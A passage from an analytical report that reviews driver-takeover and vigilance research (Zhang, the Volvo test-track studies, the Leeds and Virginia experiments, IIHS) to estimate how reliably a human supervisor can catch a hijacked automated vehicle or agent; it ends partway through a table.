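- Can design repair the rest? Better alerts, fewer prompts and clearer evidence might raise the catch rate enough to make a person worth relying on. If the improvement is small, the money would do more good if designers spent it on automatic checks and on limiting what a hijacked agent can reach.

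## How long drivers take to regain control

A driver whose car turns the wrong way has to correct course before the car reaches another vehicle, a barrier or the edge of the road. Researchers have timed drivers taking over in well over a hundred experiments, nearly always after an alert that a hijacked car wouldn't give. In a few experiments they left out the alert, and those results are the closest available evidence on hijacking.

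### What 129 studies measured

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In each study, a car with Level 2 automation or above drove itself until an alert or an event on the road required the driver to take over. The studies provided 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

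Differences in the task explain much of that range. In one experiment, drivers only had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car gave them a 60-second countdown, and they took 19.8 seconds.

To isolate the effect of a single condition, Zhang and colleagues compared groups within the same experiment that differed in one respect.

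| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A larger time budget instead of a smaller one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| A visual task, such as reading, with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| A second takeover instead of a first | −1.00 s |

The first row shows that drivers take longer to regain control when they have more time to do so. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a driver's ability to act quickly from her motivation to do so. A driver with 15 seconds available may check the mirrors and adjust her seat before touching the wheel. Takeover time is therefore partly a choice, and an average that includes unhurried takeovers will overstate how long drivers need in an emergency.

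Other features of the experiments make drivers look faster than they would be on an ordinary commute. Drivers were a second quicker the second time they took over, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition. A person monitoring an agent would have had no such practice before their first hijacking. The averages also omit drivers who never reacted. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt, and only five used a real car.

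The 520 group averages have a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, but this doesn't show how much individual drivers differ. Two groups that each averaged 2.7 seconds would add almost nothing to this figure, even if one driver in each group had taken 10 seconds. Groups with longer averages also had a wider spread of individual times, with a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow the average driver probably also produce more very slow drivers.

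Drivers who received a takeover request were 0.58 seconds faster than drivers in the same experiment who didn't. Across all experiments, the mean was lower without a request (2.40 seconds, from only 34 of the 520 averages) than with one (2.75 seconds), but experiments without a request tended to involve Level 2 driving, where the driver was already supposed to be watching the road. The within-experiment comparison is therefore the better guide to how much longer a driver would take if a hijacked car gave no alert.

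### How much time a driver should have

When a Level 3 car can detect that it needs help, the practical problem is how early it should alert the driver. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers had recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds for taking over. Many experiments use 7 seconds, although some researchers found that drivers given that long still poorly understood what was happening around them.

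For ten of the studies, Liang and colleagues subtracted the typical takeover time from the recommended time budget. Drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, which left another 6 seconds of the recommended budget. So takeover time, which is what most experiments measure, is less than a third of the time researchers think a driver needs.

Liang and colleagues also cite records of 1,143 takeovers from road tests by four manufacturers. The average takeover time was 1.14 seconds overall and ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across manufacturers. These drivers were much faster than those in simulators, but people who are testing an automated car have good reason to expect it to fail.

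Giving drivers more warning eventually stops helping. When a takeover request comes long before any visible problem, the driver may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang's 2026 doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested 57 drivers in a simulator under nine combinations of traffic and distraction. Safety and comfort were best when drivers had about 5 to 6 seconds left after taking over. Liang proposes that a car should predict each driver's takeover time and add a similar margin, but even her best prediction model, which used data on each driver's background, awareness of the scene and spare mental capacity, was wrong by 0.88 seconds on average.

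Mercedes-Benz gives its Level 3 drivers 10 seconds to take over, according to Liang, which is comfortably more than the average driver needs. But a car can give 10 seconds' warning only if it detects the problem in advance. Liang studies only planned takeovers, such as those at the end of a motorway section where the system is allowed to drive. She excludes sudden emergencies because they leave too little time, and says they need an automated fallback. A hijacked car that turns without warning would be one of these emergencies.

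### From the first input to safe control

Takeover time ends when the driver starts to correct, so it doesn't measure how good the correction is. Zhang and colleagues mention several experiments in which drivers under time pressure reacted fast but dangerously, by braking or steering too hard. Liang's results suggest a reason. Her drivers' awareness of their surroundings mostly determined how soon they looked at the road or pressed the takeover button, while their spare mental capacity mattered more for how well they then steered and braked. A quick reaction is therefore weak evidence that a driver will steer and brake well.

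Part of the difficulty is physical. People driving by hand steer where they look without much thought. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that automated steering breaks this link between eyes and hands, because where the driver looks no longer affects the steering. It cites an experiment in which drivers who had just taken over from automatic steering strayed further sideways around an obstacle, and came closer to hitting it, than drivers who had been steering all along.

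Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, measured how long this unsteadiness lasts. They analysed 704 takeovers from two simulator experiments on a city route. The drivers played a puzzle game on a phone until the car alerted them, typically 5 seconds before it stopped driving itself. The researchers tracked each measurement until its average stopped changing. Drivers' eyes settled on the road about 2 seconds after the takeover. Their steering took about 8 seconds to settle, their speed took 8 to 10 seconds, and their heart rate took longer.

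Typical experiments give drivers about 6 seconds' warning, so many drivers would still be unsteady when they reached the hazard. But the 8 seconds may partly reflect the route, because the car handed over control before crosswalks, a complicated junction, a school and a parking space, where even a driver who had been in control all along would steer and change speed. In another team's experiments, which Gruden and colleagues cite, drivers said "stable" aloud once they felt fully in control, which took between 11.5 and 28.7 seconds on average.

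*Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* adds this delay to the time a driver needs and compares the total with the time budget. If the total is too large, the proposed system strengthens its warning and brakes or steadies the car. An average takeover of 2.7 seconds followed by 8 seconds of unsteady steering would come to nearly 11 seconds. A driver can avoid some hazards sooner, since she can brake for an obstacle before her steering has settled. The total is a fairer estimate for a narrow lane between a barrier and oncoming traffic, where unsteady steering could be as dangerous as steering late.

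### When the car drifts without an alert

To study silent steering failures, Mole and colleagues had 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds supervise a simulated car as it rounded a bend at 8 metres per second, about 18 mph. Each completed 192 short trials, pulling a paddle behind the wheel to take over when the car drifted. In half the trials, they also listened for target letters in a stream of spoken letters.

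The time budget here is the time to lane crossing, which the researchers calculated when the fault began and again when the driver took over. On average, without the listening task,

time left at takeover = 0.33 s + 0.36 × time available at the start.

The driver's reaction time is the time available minus the time left when the driver reacts. In the sharpest fault that the researchers repeated, the car would have left its lane after 2.2 seconds. The equation gives a reaction time of 1.1 seconds, leaving 1.1 seconds. In the gentlest repeated fault, the car would have left its lane after 9.6 seconds. The equation gives a reaction time of 5.8 seconds, leaving 3.8 seconds. So drivers reacted much later to a subtle drift than to an obvious one, but with more time left.

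Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers may respond to error that has built up over time, so a small error takes longer than a large one to reach the level they feel they must correct. Reaction times also varied more for gentle drifts, which makes an average least informative there. About 61% of the predicted variation in the time left at takeover came from differences between trials by the same driver, and 35% from differences between drivers. Employing only quick drivers would therefore address the smaller source of variation.

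The participants left the road in only 0.25% of trials. The researchers then used their results to predict how quickly a car on a real road would leave its lane if it stopped turning partway round a bend. On a rural bend with a radius of 500 metres, at 60 mph, it would take 1.6 seconds. On a gentler motorway bend at 70 mph, it would take 2.7 seconds. These are the times until half the car is over the line, so part of it would enter the next lane sooner.

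In the model, a takeover is too late if less than 0.5 seconds remains. For a fault that allows 2 seconds, the model predicts that 1.3% of failures would end with the car out of its lane, or 4.4% if the driver were also doing the listening task. Mole and colleagues treat figures like these as a best case because their participants met no traffic, had little to distract them and encountered failures repeatedly. However, the simulator did not move or make driving sounds, which may have slowed participants' reactions, since a driver in a real car could feel it start to drift.

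To allow for surprise, the researchers added one second, roughly the difference Zhang and colleagues found between a first and a second takeover. The model then predicted that more than 75% of failures on both bends would end in a lane exit. In the equation, without the added second, the average driver takes over on the motorway bend with about 1.3 seconds left. The added second leaves her 0.3 seconds, less than the 0.5 seconds she needs. On the rural bend she has only 0.9 seconds before the second is added, so the car leaves its lane before she acts.

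The 75% figure is more useful as a test of how fragile the good results are than as a forecast. The extra second is based largely on experiments with alerts, and surprise might add less time when drivers can see the car leaving the road. But even an extra half second would remove much of the margin on either bend.

### A curve that the car could not follow

Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, first produced a failure in a Volkswagen and a Tesla on country roads. The cars' Level 2 systems could corner only up to a fixed sideways acceleration, so in a tight bend the car could run wide into the oncoming lane. The researchers then reproduced this failure in a moving simulator with 32 drivers aged 24 to 46.

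The simulated car drove almost 9 kilometres without a mistake. Then, in a bend with a radius of 190 metres, the automated system reached its limit and the car crossed the centre line as another vehicle approached. The system was active for 31 of the 32 drivers, and all 31 left their lane. The other driver had little confidence in such systems and had already overridden it to steer by hand.

The 31 drivers reacted quickly once they noticed a problem. On average, they first moved their hands 0.37 seconds after the front tyre reached the centre line, and began steering about 0.4 seconds after that. A takeover time of roughly 0.8 seconds would be among the fastest that Zhang and colleagues collected. But the drivers started reacting too late, because they recognised a problem only when the car was close to the line or crossing it. They needed more time to turn the wheel far enough, and spent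 an average of 1.91 seconds and 40 metres in the oncoming lane. The two vehicles were 2.75 seconds from a collision at the moment of crossing, so the average driver returned with less than a second to spare.

The drivers started with their hands off the wheel, which slowed them. The system allowed this for up to 15 seconds, and 29 of the 31 drivers had their hands on or between their knees when the car reached the line. Paula and colleagues estimate that the full steering reaction, including turning the wheel, takes 1.18 to 1.74 seconds in such a car, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 seconds in ordinary driving. Experience with driver assistance made no significant difference.

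The drivers in the experiment were attentive and had nothing else to do. But the car had handled earlier bends correctly, and a driver could have stayed in her lane only by suspecting that it would fail on this one. The result is therefore weak evidence about failures that develop slowly, but quite strong evidence about failures that look normal until the last moment, which is how an attacker would want a hijacking to look.

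The simulated car did give a warning, but only 0.35 seconds after it had crossed the line. Late warnings occur in real cars too. In the tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars issued takeover requests an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lanes. Few drivers could use so short a warning, so these failures were almost silent in practice.

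In a second scenario, Paula and colleagues had the car brake for an obstacle that wasn't in its path, with a truck following behind. The driver could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator. Seven of the 32 drivers did so before the car stopped. Nine did nothing, nine rested a foot on the accelerator without pressing it, and seven pressed the brake. Half the participants had read an explanation of how to override the system, and they did no better than the others.

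Even the seven who succeeded took an average of 0.82 seconds to move a foot and another 1.09 seconds to press the pedal. Accelerating during an emergency stop goes against habit, unlike steering back into a lane, which is habitual. Takeover times measured for familiar responses may therefore underestimate how long a person would need to correct a hijack that requires an unusual response.

### Why an average makes a poor safety limit

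A car travels 19.4 metres per second at 70 km/h and 33.3 metres per second at 120 km/h. If the average driver takes 2.7 seconds to take over after an alert, she would take about 3.3 seconds without one, based on the 0.58-second difference that Zhang and colleagues measured.

Estimating times for slower drivers requires further assumptions, because the 520 averages do not show how individuals vary. In several experiments that Liang and colleagues review, takeover times had a standard deviation of around 1.1 seconds between drivers. Researchers also generally find that most drivers take over fairly quickly, while a small number take much longer. The estimates in the table are therefore based on that standard deviation and a log-normal distribution (a common skewed curve), and on the assumption that a missing alert delays every driver equally.

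| Driver | Alert | Takeover time | Distance at 70 km/h | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Yes | 2.7 s | 53 m | 90 m |
| Average | No | 3.3 s | 64 m | 110 m |
| Slower than 95% of drivers | Yes | 4.8 s | 93 m | 160 m |
| Slower than 95% of drivers | No | 5.4 s | 105 m | 180 m |
| Slower than 99% of drivers | Yes | 6.2 s | 121 m | 207 m |
| Slower than 99% of drivers | No | 6.8 s | 132 m | 227 m |

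If a designer allowed drivers the average time of 2.7 seconds, about 42% would act too late with an alert, and about two-thirds would without one. At 70 km/h, a car travels 11 metres further before the driver acts if there is no alert, and at least 40 metres further if the driver is slow rather than average. To give 99% of drivers enough time, the designer would have to allow more than twice the average.

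The distances end at the driver's first input. If she then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs another 27 metres to stop from 70 km/h and 79 metres from 120 km/h. From 120 km/h, an average driver without an alert would travel about 190 metres in total before stopping.

These times would overestimate how long drivers take in some emergencies, because drivers act faster when they can see danger, as they did in the Leeds and German experiments. But a car that steers the wrong way leaves less time than one approaching an obstacle far ahead. It enters another lane after moving only a metre or two sideways, and a hijacked car could turn more sharply than one that drifts. On the motorway bend in Mole and colleagues' example, the car leaves its lane after 2.7 seconds, just as a driver who took the average time from the table would touch the wheel.

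Zhang and colleagues warn against using their data to set a general safe time budget. Crashes depend on the slowest responses, including those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and averages contain very little information about them. The table has the same gap, since it assumes that every driver eventually reacts.

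## Whether a watching driver recognises that the car is wrong

A driver can't correct a wrong turn until she realises it is wrong. Some drivers watch a car make a mistake and respond too late, or never, because they think the car is handling the situation. In test-track experiments at Volvo, which provide the most detailed evidence, 21 of 76 drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at.

### What a driver loses by not steering

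Automated steering can weaken all three levels of situation awareness described by Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her research on pilots: perception, comprehension and projection. At the building site, the driver has to see the cones, understand that they mark a closed lane and anticipate that the car will soon be in it.

A driver who only watches notices less because she no longer has to look at the road. When she steers by hand, she must check the road every few moments to stay on it, and she also feels it through the wheel.

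Researchers first noticed the effect on comprehension in aircraft. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2019) describes research from the 1970s and 1980s in which pilots who had handed over control were slower to detect a change in how the aircraft responded, and recovered less well, than pilots flying by hand. Endsley and a colleague later argued that people who interact less with a system know less about its state.

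Predicting what the car will do next is easier for someone who is steering, because she knows what she is about to do. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* found that drivers looked further ahead when the car steered itself. It suggests that they were trying to make up for losing the signal their own steering gave them about where the car was going. This matters for hijacking because a driver with only a vague idea of what the car will do next has little to compare a wrong turn with.

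Awareness also takes time to return. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers’ lane changing*, drivers who left partial automation to overtake took a second longer to start changing lanes than drivers who had been in control throughout. Their speed and position still varied more during the manoeuvre, even though it was not urgent and they had chosen when to do it.

Researchers often describe such drivers as "out of the loop", but they have used the phrase for anything from letting go of the wheel to daydreaming. Merat and colleagues, a working group from universities and carmakers, proposed stricter definitions. A driver is in the loop if she physically controls the car and monitors the situation. She is on the loop if she monitors without controlling the car, and out of the loop if she isn't monitoring, even if she is steering. The group regards these as points on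 a continuum.

A Level 2 driver with her hands off the wheel is supposed to be on the loop, supervising the car. The UN rule for Level 2 acknowledges that checks on her hands and eyes can't establish whether she is. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) links poor supervision of automation to the mind's tendency to wander.

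### Thirty minutes of good driving, then an obstacle

Victor and colleagues recruited 106 Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that drove itself almost perfectly for half an hour, following another car at up to 70 km/h on a rural test track. The car ahead then swerved to reveal a stationary object about 3 seconds away, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag.

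In the first experiment, the car braked for the obstacle by itself. The researchers asked the 30 drivers to supervise but told them little about the system's limits. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a time, and one spent almost 40 seconds looking at the middle of the steering wheel. Another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver took the wheel and steered before the automatic braking began. Sixteen did not intervene and felt no impulse to, most often because they trusted the car.

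The researchers tried to correct this in the second and third experiments. The car would not brake for the obstacle, and it reminded drivers to watch the road if they looked away for too long. The 16 drivers in the second experiment read a two-page manual that stressed their duty to supervise. The 60 in the third had half an hour of training, usually some days beforehand, with videos of situations where they would have to act. In training, they were also told that the system did not detect objects on the road.

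The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for more than 8 seconds. Even so, 5 of the 16 drivers hit the garbage bag, and in the third experiment 16 of the 60 hit the bag or the inflatable car. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last 2 seconds.

Most of those who crashed said that they had trusted the car or had realised too late that they needed to act. One said that the car "had acted error-free during the drive thus far". Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the obstacle but wrongly expects the car to deal with it. They compare it to two players who each leave a ball for the other.

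The test track may have encouraged some of this. There was no other traffic, researchers sat in the back, and hitting a garbage bag isn't very frightening. Two of the five drivers who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene, and some drivers commented that a collision in a controlled test was probably harmless. But drivers who know they are being studied usually have a reason to behave well, and these had used the system for only half an hour, whereas an owner might have had months to build up trust.

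An earlier event in the second experiment is closer to a hijack than the crashes are. After about 15 minutes, the car slowly drifted into the lane to its left, which the drivers had not asked it to do. Ten of the 16 drivers steered it back. The other six let it continue until it returned by itself, which took between 8 and 18 seconds, even though they had plenty of time to act and the car was plainly in the wrong lane. Perhaps the empty road made the drift seem unimportant.

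That experience also did not protect the group as a whole, since nearly a third of them hit the bag 15 minutes later. Either a lesson about drifting does not carry over to obstacles, or 15 minutes of good driving by the car is enough to restore trust.

### Trust, and hands on the wheel

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed videos of the 76 drivers to find when each first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. The obstacle came briefly into view over a crest about 11 seconds ahead, then disappeared behind the leading car, so drivers had an early clue as well as the final 3 seconds.

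After the event, drivers rated how far they had trusted the car to handle it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Pipkorn and colleagues compared the 46 drivers with high trust to the 26 with low trust, leaving out four in the middle. The times below are medians, in seconds before the car reached the obstacle. A driver who never took a given action counts as zero.

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who crashed | 21 of 46 | 0 of 26 |
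| First sign of surprise | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Hands on the wheel, if not there already | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Start of steering | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |

Both groups noticed something unusual at about the same time, but drivers with low trust put their hands on the wheel more than a second earlier and steered 0.8 seconds earlier, which is about 16 metres at 70 km/h. Every low-trust driver took over in time, so the test was not simply too fast, even though three seconds is close to an average takeover time.

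Drivers rated their trust after they knew whether they had crashed, and "I trusted the car" is a convenient explanation for having done nothing. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The division into high and low trust therefore depends on drivers' memory, although the timings do not. The association is strong, but it doesn't prove that trust caused the crashes.

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel had no clear benefit in the third experiment. Half the drivers had to keep their hands on it, and the car reminded them if they let go. Nine of these 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without the requirement. Most of the nine had a hand on the wheel as they approached the obstacle. The two groups also started steering at similar times. With only 30 drivers in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but it shows that holding the wheel is not enough to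 prevent a crash.

Drivers might respond better to a hijacked car that turns sharply than to one heading for an obstacle, because they can feel the wheel move if they are holding it. Pipkorn and colleagues note that a driver holding the wheel may counter an abrupt steering error by reflex, before understanding what is happening. They also cite a study in which drivers dealt better with a silent drift out of the lane when the car responded to ignored warnings by requiring hands on the wheel. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites another study in which hands-on drivers reacted faster to silent failures than hands-off drivers.

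### What distinguished the 55 who avoided the obstacle

All 55 drivers who avoided the obstacle had their hands on the wheel and had started to steer at least a second before they reached it, and six of them also braked. Of the 21 who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked.

Low trust accounts for many of the successes but not all. Of the 55 drivers who avoided the crash, 25 had trusted the car highly, and high-trust drivers overall were slightly more likely to avoid the crash than not. These 25 tended to show surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, although the difference did not meet the strict statistical threshold that Pipkorn and colleagues had set. They suggest that the 25 were still following the movement of the car ahead closely, while those who crashed were watching only in a general way.

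Differences in where drivers looked support this to some extent. About 86% of the drivers who avoided the obstacle were watching the road shortly before it first came into view, compared with about 70% of those who crashed. In the third experiment, 38% of those who crashed glanced away at some point in the last 5 seconds, compared with 7% of the others. Nearly everyone was looking at the obstacle at the end, but many of the drivers who crashed had been watching less carefully until then, so inattention was part of their problem.

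In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues found warning signs much earlier in the drive. Drivers who later crashed were more likely to have looked at the road too little, stared fixedly ahead, or responded slowly to the car's reminders. Looking too little was the most common sign, found in 70% of the drivers who crashed. An algorithm that combined all three signs separated these drivers from the rest very well. A rule derived from 21 crashes may do worse with new drivers, but it suggests that failures of recognition are not random. If so, a car might be able to predict which drivers are unlikely to step in when needed.

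The 55 drivers who acted in time matter as much as the 21 who didn't, because they show that an ordinary driver can supervise a very reliable system for half an hour and still act within 3 seconds, without an alert. A 72% catch rate would be valuable as an extra layer of protection, but it is poor for a backstop, since more than one failure in four would get through.

### Waiting to see what the car will do

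Drivers have also hesitated in studies outside Volvo. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested 96 people in a modified Infiniti with Level 2 automation. The training described the steering system accurately to some drivers and as better or worse than it was to others. On a test track, a slow car was then suddenly revealed ahead of some drivers, while for others the steering failed and the car began to leave its lane.

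Several drivers who were attentive and looking ahead did not brake for the slow car. They said they wanted to "see what the car would do". They had some reason to wait, because their cruise control could slow down for a vehicle ahead. But waiting leaves a driver less time to brake if the cruise control doesn't respond.

Drivers whose training had described a highly capable system took their hands off the wheel more often on public roads, regardless of the system's actual ability. But neither the training nor the system's ability changed how quickly drivers responded to the surprise. Afterwards, drivers in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, even though their stated trust in the car did not fall significantly.

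The 2026 hazard-perception study gives a clearer comparison with ordinary driving. In a moving simulator at Leeds, 48 people drove through a town at 30 mph, sometimes by hand and sometimes with hands-off Level 2 automation. Pedestrians approached the road and oncoming cars prepared to turn across it. In half of these events, the driver had to act. In the rest, the pedestrian stopped at the kerb or the other car waited.

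Drivers generally saw the hazards equally early whether they were driving by hand or the car was driving itself. In one case, a pedestrian who approached from the left and then stopped, they looked sooner under automation, perhaps because they had attention to spare. But in all three events that became dangerous, they braked or steered later under automation, by about 1 second for a pedestrian crossing from the left and for an oncoming car, and by 0.6 seconds for a pedestrian crossing from the right. When driving by hand, they often slowed before the danger had developed, but under automation they tended to wait until it had. They were also less likely under automation to react to the pedestrians who turned out to be harmless.

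Drivers took longer to notice pedestrians coming from the left in the dark, but darkness didn't significantly change how soon they acted in the dangerous events. The delay under automation therefore doesn't seem to come from difficulty seeing.

Misplaced trust doesn't obviously explain the delay either. The researchers had told participants that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard, and the events came about once a minute, so nobody had a long stretch of flawless driving that might have made them complacent. Part of the delay may come from the instructions, which asked drivers to keep the automation on as much as possible. Someone driving by hand can ease off the accelerator without giving anything up, but here even a light, precautionary touch of the brake switched the system off. A supervisor can know that the car won't help and still put off interrupting it. Real drivers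 face a similar choice, since they have the automation in order to use it.

### When the car makes an unexpected move

In most of these experiments, the car carried on when it should have avoided something. A hijacked car might instead do something active, such as turning. *Do you trust me?* (2023), a study by researchers at Virginia Tech and Ford, looked at how people respond when a car suddenly brakes or swerves.

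The 36 participants spent about two hours on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself. A person in the back seat was in fact controlling it, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The participants knew that this person could take over, but not that he was driving. Most of the trip was in a simulated Level 3 mode, in which they did not have to watch the road. Afterwards, on a test track, the car approached a cardboard box at 45 mph and either braked or swerved around it.

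Of the 34 people for whom video was available, eleven reached for the steering wheel and only two took control, both by braking. About two-thirds had been looking at the road just before the manoeuvre began. Once it began, drivers looked mainly towards the box and the car ahead. In the swerving group, the share of time spent looking towards the right of the windscreen, where the box now was, rose from 6% to 51%.

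The car was right to avoid the box, so letting it continue was the correct decision. The result does not directly measure how many people would have stopped a wrong manoeuvre. When the car manoeuvred unexpectedly, most people looked towards the cause and let the car continue. Some of them might have intervened if there had been no box.

Intervention rates also vary widely with the situation. *Do you trust me?* cites a simulator study in which 16% to 26% of drivers intervened when the car braked hard for a vehicle cutting in, and another in which more than half intervened while the car was bringing itself to a safe state. The manoeuvres on the Virginia track were fairly gentle, and a second driver in the back may have reassured people, so the intervention rate there, two out of 34, is probably near the low end.

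### Reading a strange turn as competence

Pipkorn and colleagues offer an explanation for why trust delays action. In their account, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, and a person acts when the prediction is wrong by enough. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle's image grows faster and faster. A driver steering by hand responds early, but a driver who expects the car to brake predicts that the image will grow for a while and then stop, so what she sees matches her prediction until very late.

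They did not test this directly, but they cite an experiment consistent with it. When the car ahead braked, drivers whose adaptive cruise control had failed without alerting them took longer to brake than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never slows for other traffic.

The same reasoning may also apply to a hijacked car. A driver who trusts her car will probably assume that an odd turn has a reason. The car may have detected something she missed, or received news of a diversion. Usually she would be right. If her car has surprised her 100 times, 99 of them for good reason, overriding it every time would have been a mistake 99 times, and sometimes a dangerous one. *Do you trust me?* cites another simulator study, in which drivers who had to take over during an automated emergency lane change tended to leave the lane unsafely or hit the obstacle. Letting the car finish is a sensible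 habit, but an attacker can exploit it even when the driver is careful.

The direct evidence for this step is thin, consisting mainly of the six Volvo drivers who let the car drift and the 32 people in Virginia who let the car avoid a box. None of the experiments involved an attacker, so none measured how often drivers would recognise a hijack. An attacker could choose a place where a wrong turn looks justified, such as the building site. The error should then be harder to recognise than in the Volvo experiment, where the obstacle was in plain view and most drivers had attended a class about it. A violent swerve towards oncoming traffic would be easier to recognise, because no reasonable explanation would fit, but the driver would have very little time to correct it.

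## How attention declines during long monitoring

The Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle on the test track had supervised their car for only half an hour, whereas owners supervise theirs for months. Owners' attention may fade during a single drive, however hard they try to watch, though a rest might restore it. Over several weeks, they may also get used to doing something else while the car drives, a habit that rest won't break.

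### Mackworth's clock

In the 1940s, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test, which he described in 1948. A pointer moved round a blank clock face one small step per second, and occasionally jumped two steps at once. The watcher had to press a key whenever he saw a double jump. The watch lasted two hours, with 12 double jumps at irregular intervals in each half hour. Watchers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

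Psychologists have two main explanations for this vigilance decrement. According to resource theory, watching for rare events is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource faster than the brain can restore it. According to the underload account, the watcher has too little to do, gets bored and stops paying attention. In *Underload on the Road*, McWilliams and Ward (2021) apply the underload account to partly automated driving, where people have very little to do on monotonous motorways. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* describes a related state, passive fatigue, in which people tire from monotony instead of effort.

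If watching depletes a resource, a harder task should produce more misses and a faster decline, but if boredom is the problem, a harder task should hold people's attention better. The two explanations also imply opposite remedies, since a depleted driver needs breaks or less to watch and a bored one needs more to do.

Both views could be partly right. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior, and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) starts from the view that workload can harm vigilance when it is either too high or too low. This is plausible but harder to test, because almost any result would fit unless researchers specify the best workload level in advance.

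### Forty minutes of watching the road

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people supervise a simulated self-driving car for 40 minutes and watch for road hazards. The share of hazards they detected fell steeply as the drive went on, and they responded more slowly to the ones they did detect. They also rated the work as demanding and stressful, which fits resource theory better than the idea that attention declines because drivers have too little to do.

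The same team tested the two explanations against each other with 60 licensed drivers, whose average age was about 20. The car drove itself at 60 mph along a straight road in fog, past vehicles waiting at junctions. About one vehicle in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane, and drivers had to press a button when they saw one. Each vehicle was visible for a third of a second. Some drivers passed one every 4 seconds and others every 2 seconds. For half the drivers, the vehicles alternated between left and right, and for the rest the side was unpredictable.

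Drivers caught fewer of the dangerous vehicles when they had more to inspect or couldn't predict where to look. This supports resource theory, since drivers who missed vehicles out of boredom should have done better with more to do. The theory also predicts that performance will decline faster on a harder task, but the evidence for that is weaker. Detection fell by 6% over the drive in the easiest version and by 20% in the hardest, but with 15 drivers in each version, that difference could have been due to chance. As with Mackworth's clock, most of the loss came early, between the first ten minutes and the second.

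Drivers also pressed the button less often for harmless vehicles as time went on, so part of the decline came from a growing reluctance to respond at all. The practice drive may have contributed, because one in ten vehicles there was dangerous and drivers may have needed time to adjust to a lower rate. But drivers also became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones, so reluctance doesn't explain the whole decline. For someone monitoring for hijacks, reluctance matters as much as the loss of sensitivity, because a person who has never seen a hijack has good reason to stop expecting one and will need stronger evidence before acting.

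The drivers missed more in the harder versions but did not rate them as more demanding. If people can't feel their performance slipping, telling them to take a break when they notice their attention fading won't help much.

This task was very different from ordinary driving. In 40 minutes, each person inspected either 600 or 1,200 vehicles, of which 32 or 64 were dangerous, and had nothing else to look at. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed driving experiments and found that the tasks had little in common with those that established the vigilance decrement. They concluded that it was still unclear what vigilance means in real driving. In another laboratory, people watched for signals while moving through a realistic three-dimensional scene, and their detection rate did not fall.

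Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues studied this decline on real roads in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*. People drove four production cars, including a Tesla Model 3, while doing a simple detection task. Their performance on the task declined more steeply with the automation on than when they drove by hand, so the decline is unlikely to be just a product of simulators. However, the task measures how much attention a driver has available for a simple signal, and a driver who misses several signals might still notice her car turning into a closed lane.

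### Habits formed over weeks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, has studied how drivers behave after the first few drives. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, to 29 commuters around Boston for four weeks each. The drivers could choose whether to use the system. Cameras recorded when they did something that occupied their hands and usually their eyes, such as handling a phone, using the car's screen, eating or grooming.

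The drivers took part in three groups between 2016 and 2019. The table shows what share of its time on motorways and similar roads each group spent on such activities.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| 2017–18 (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
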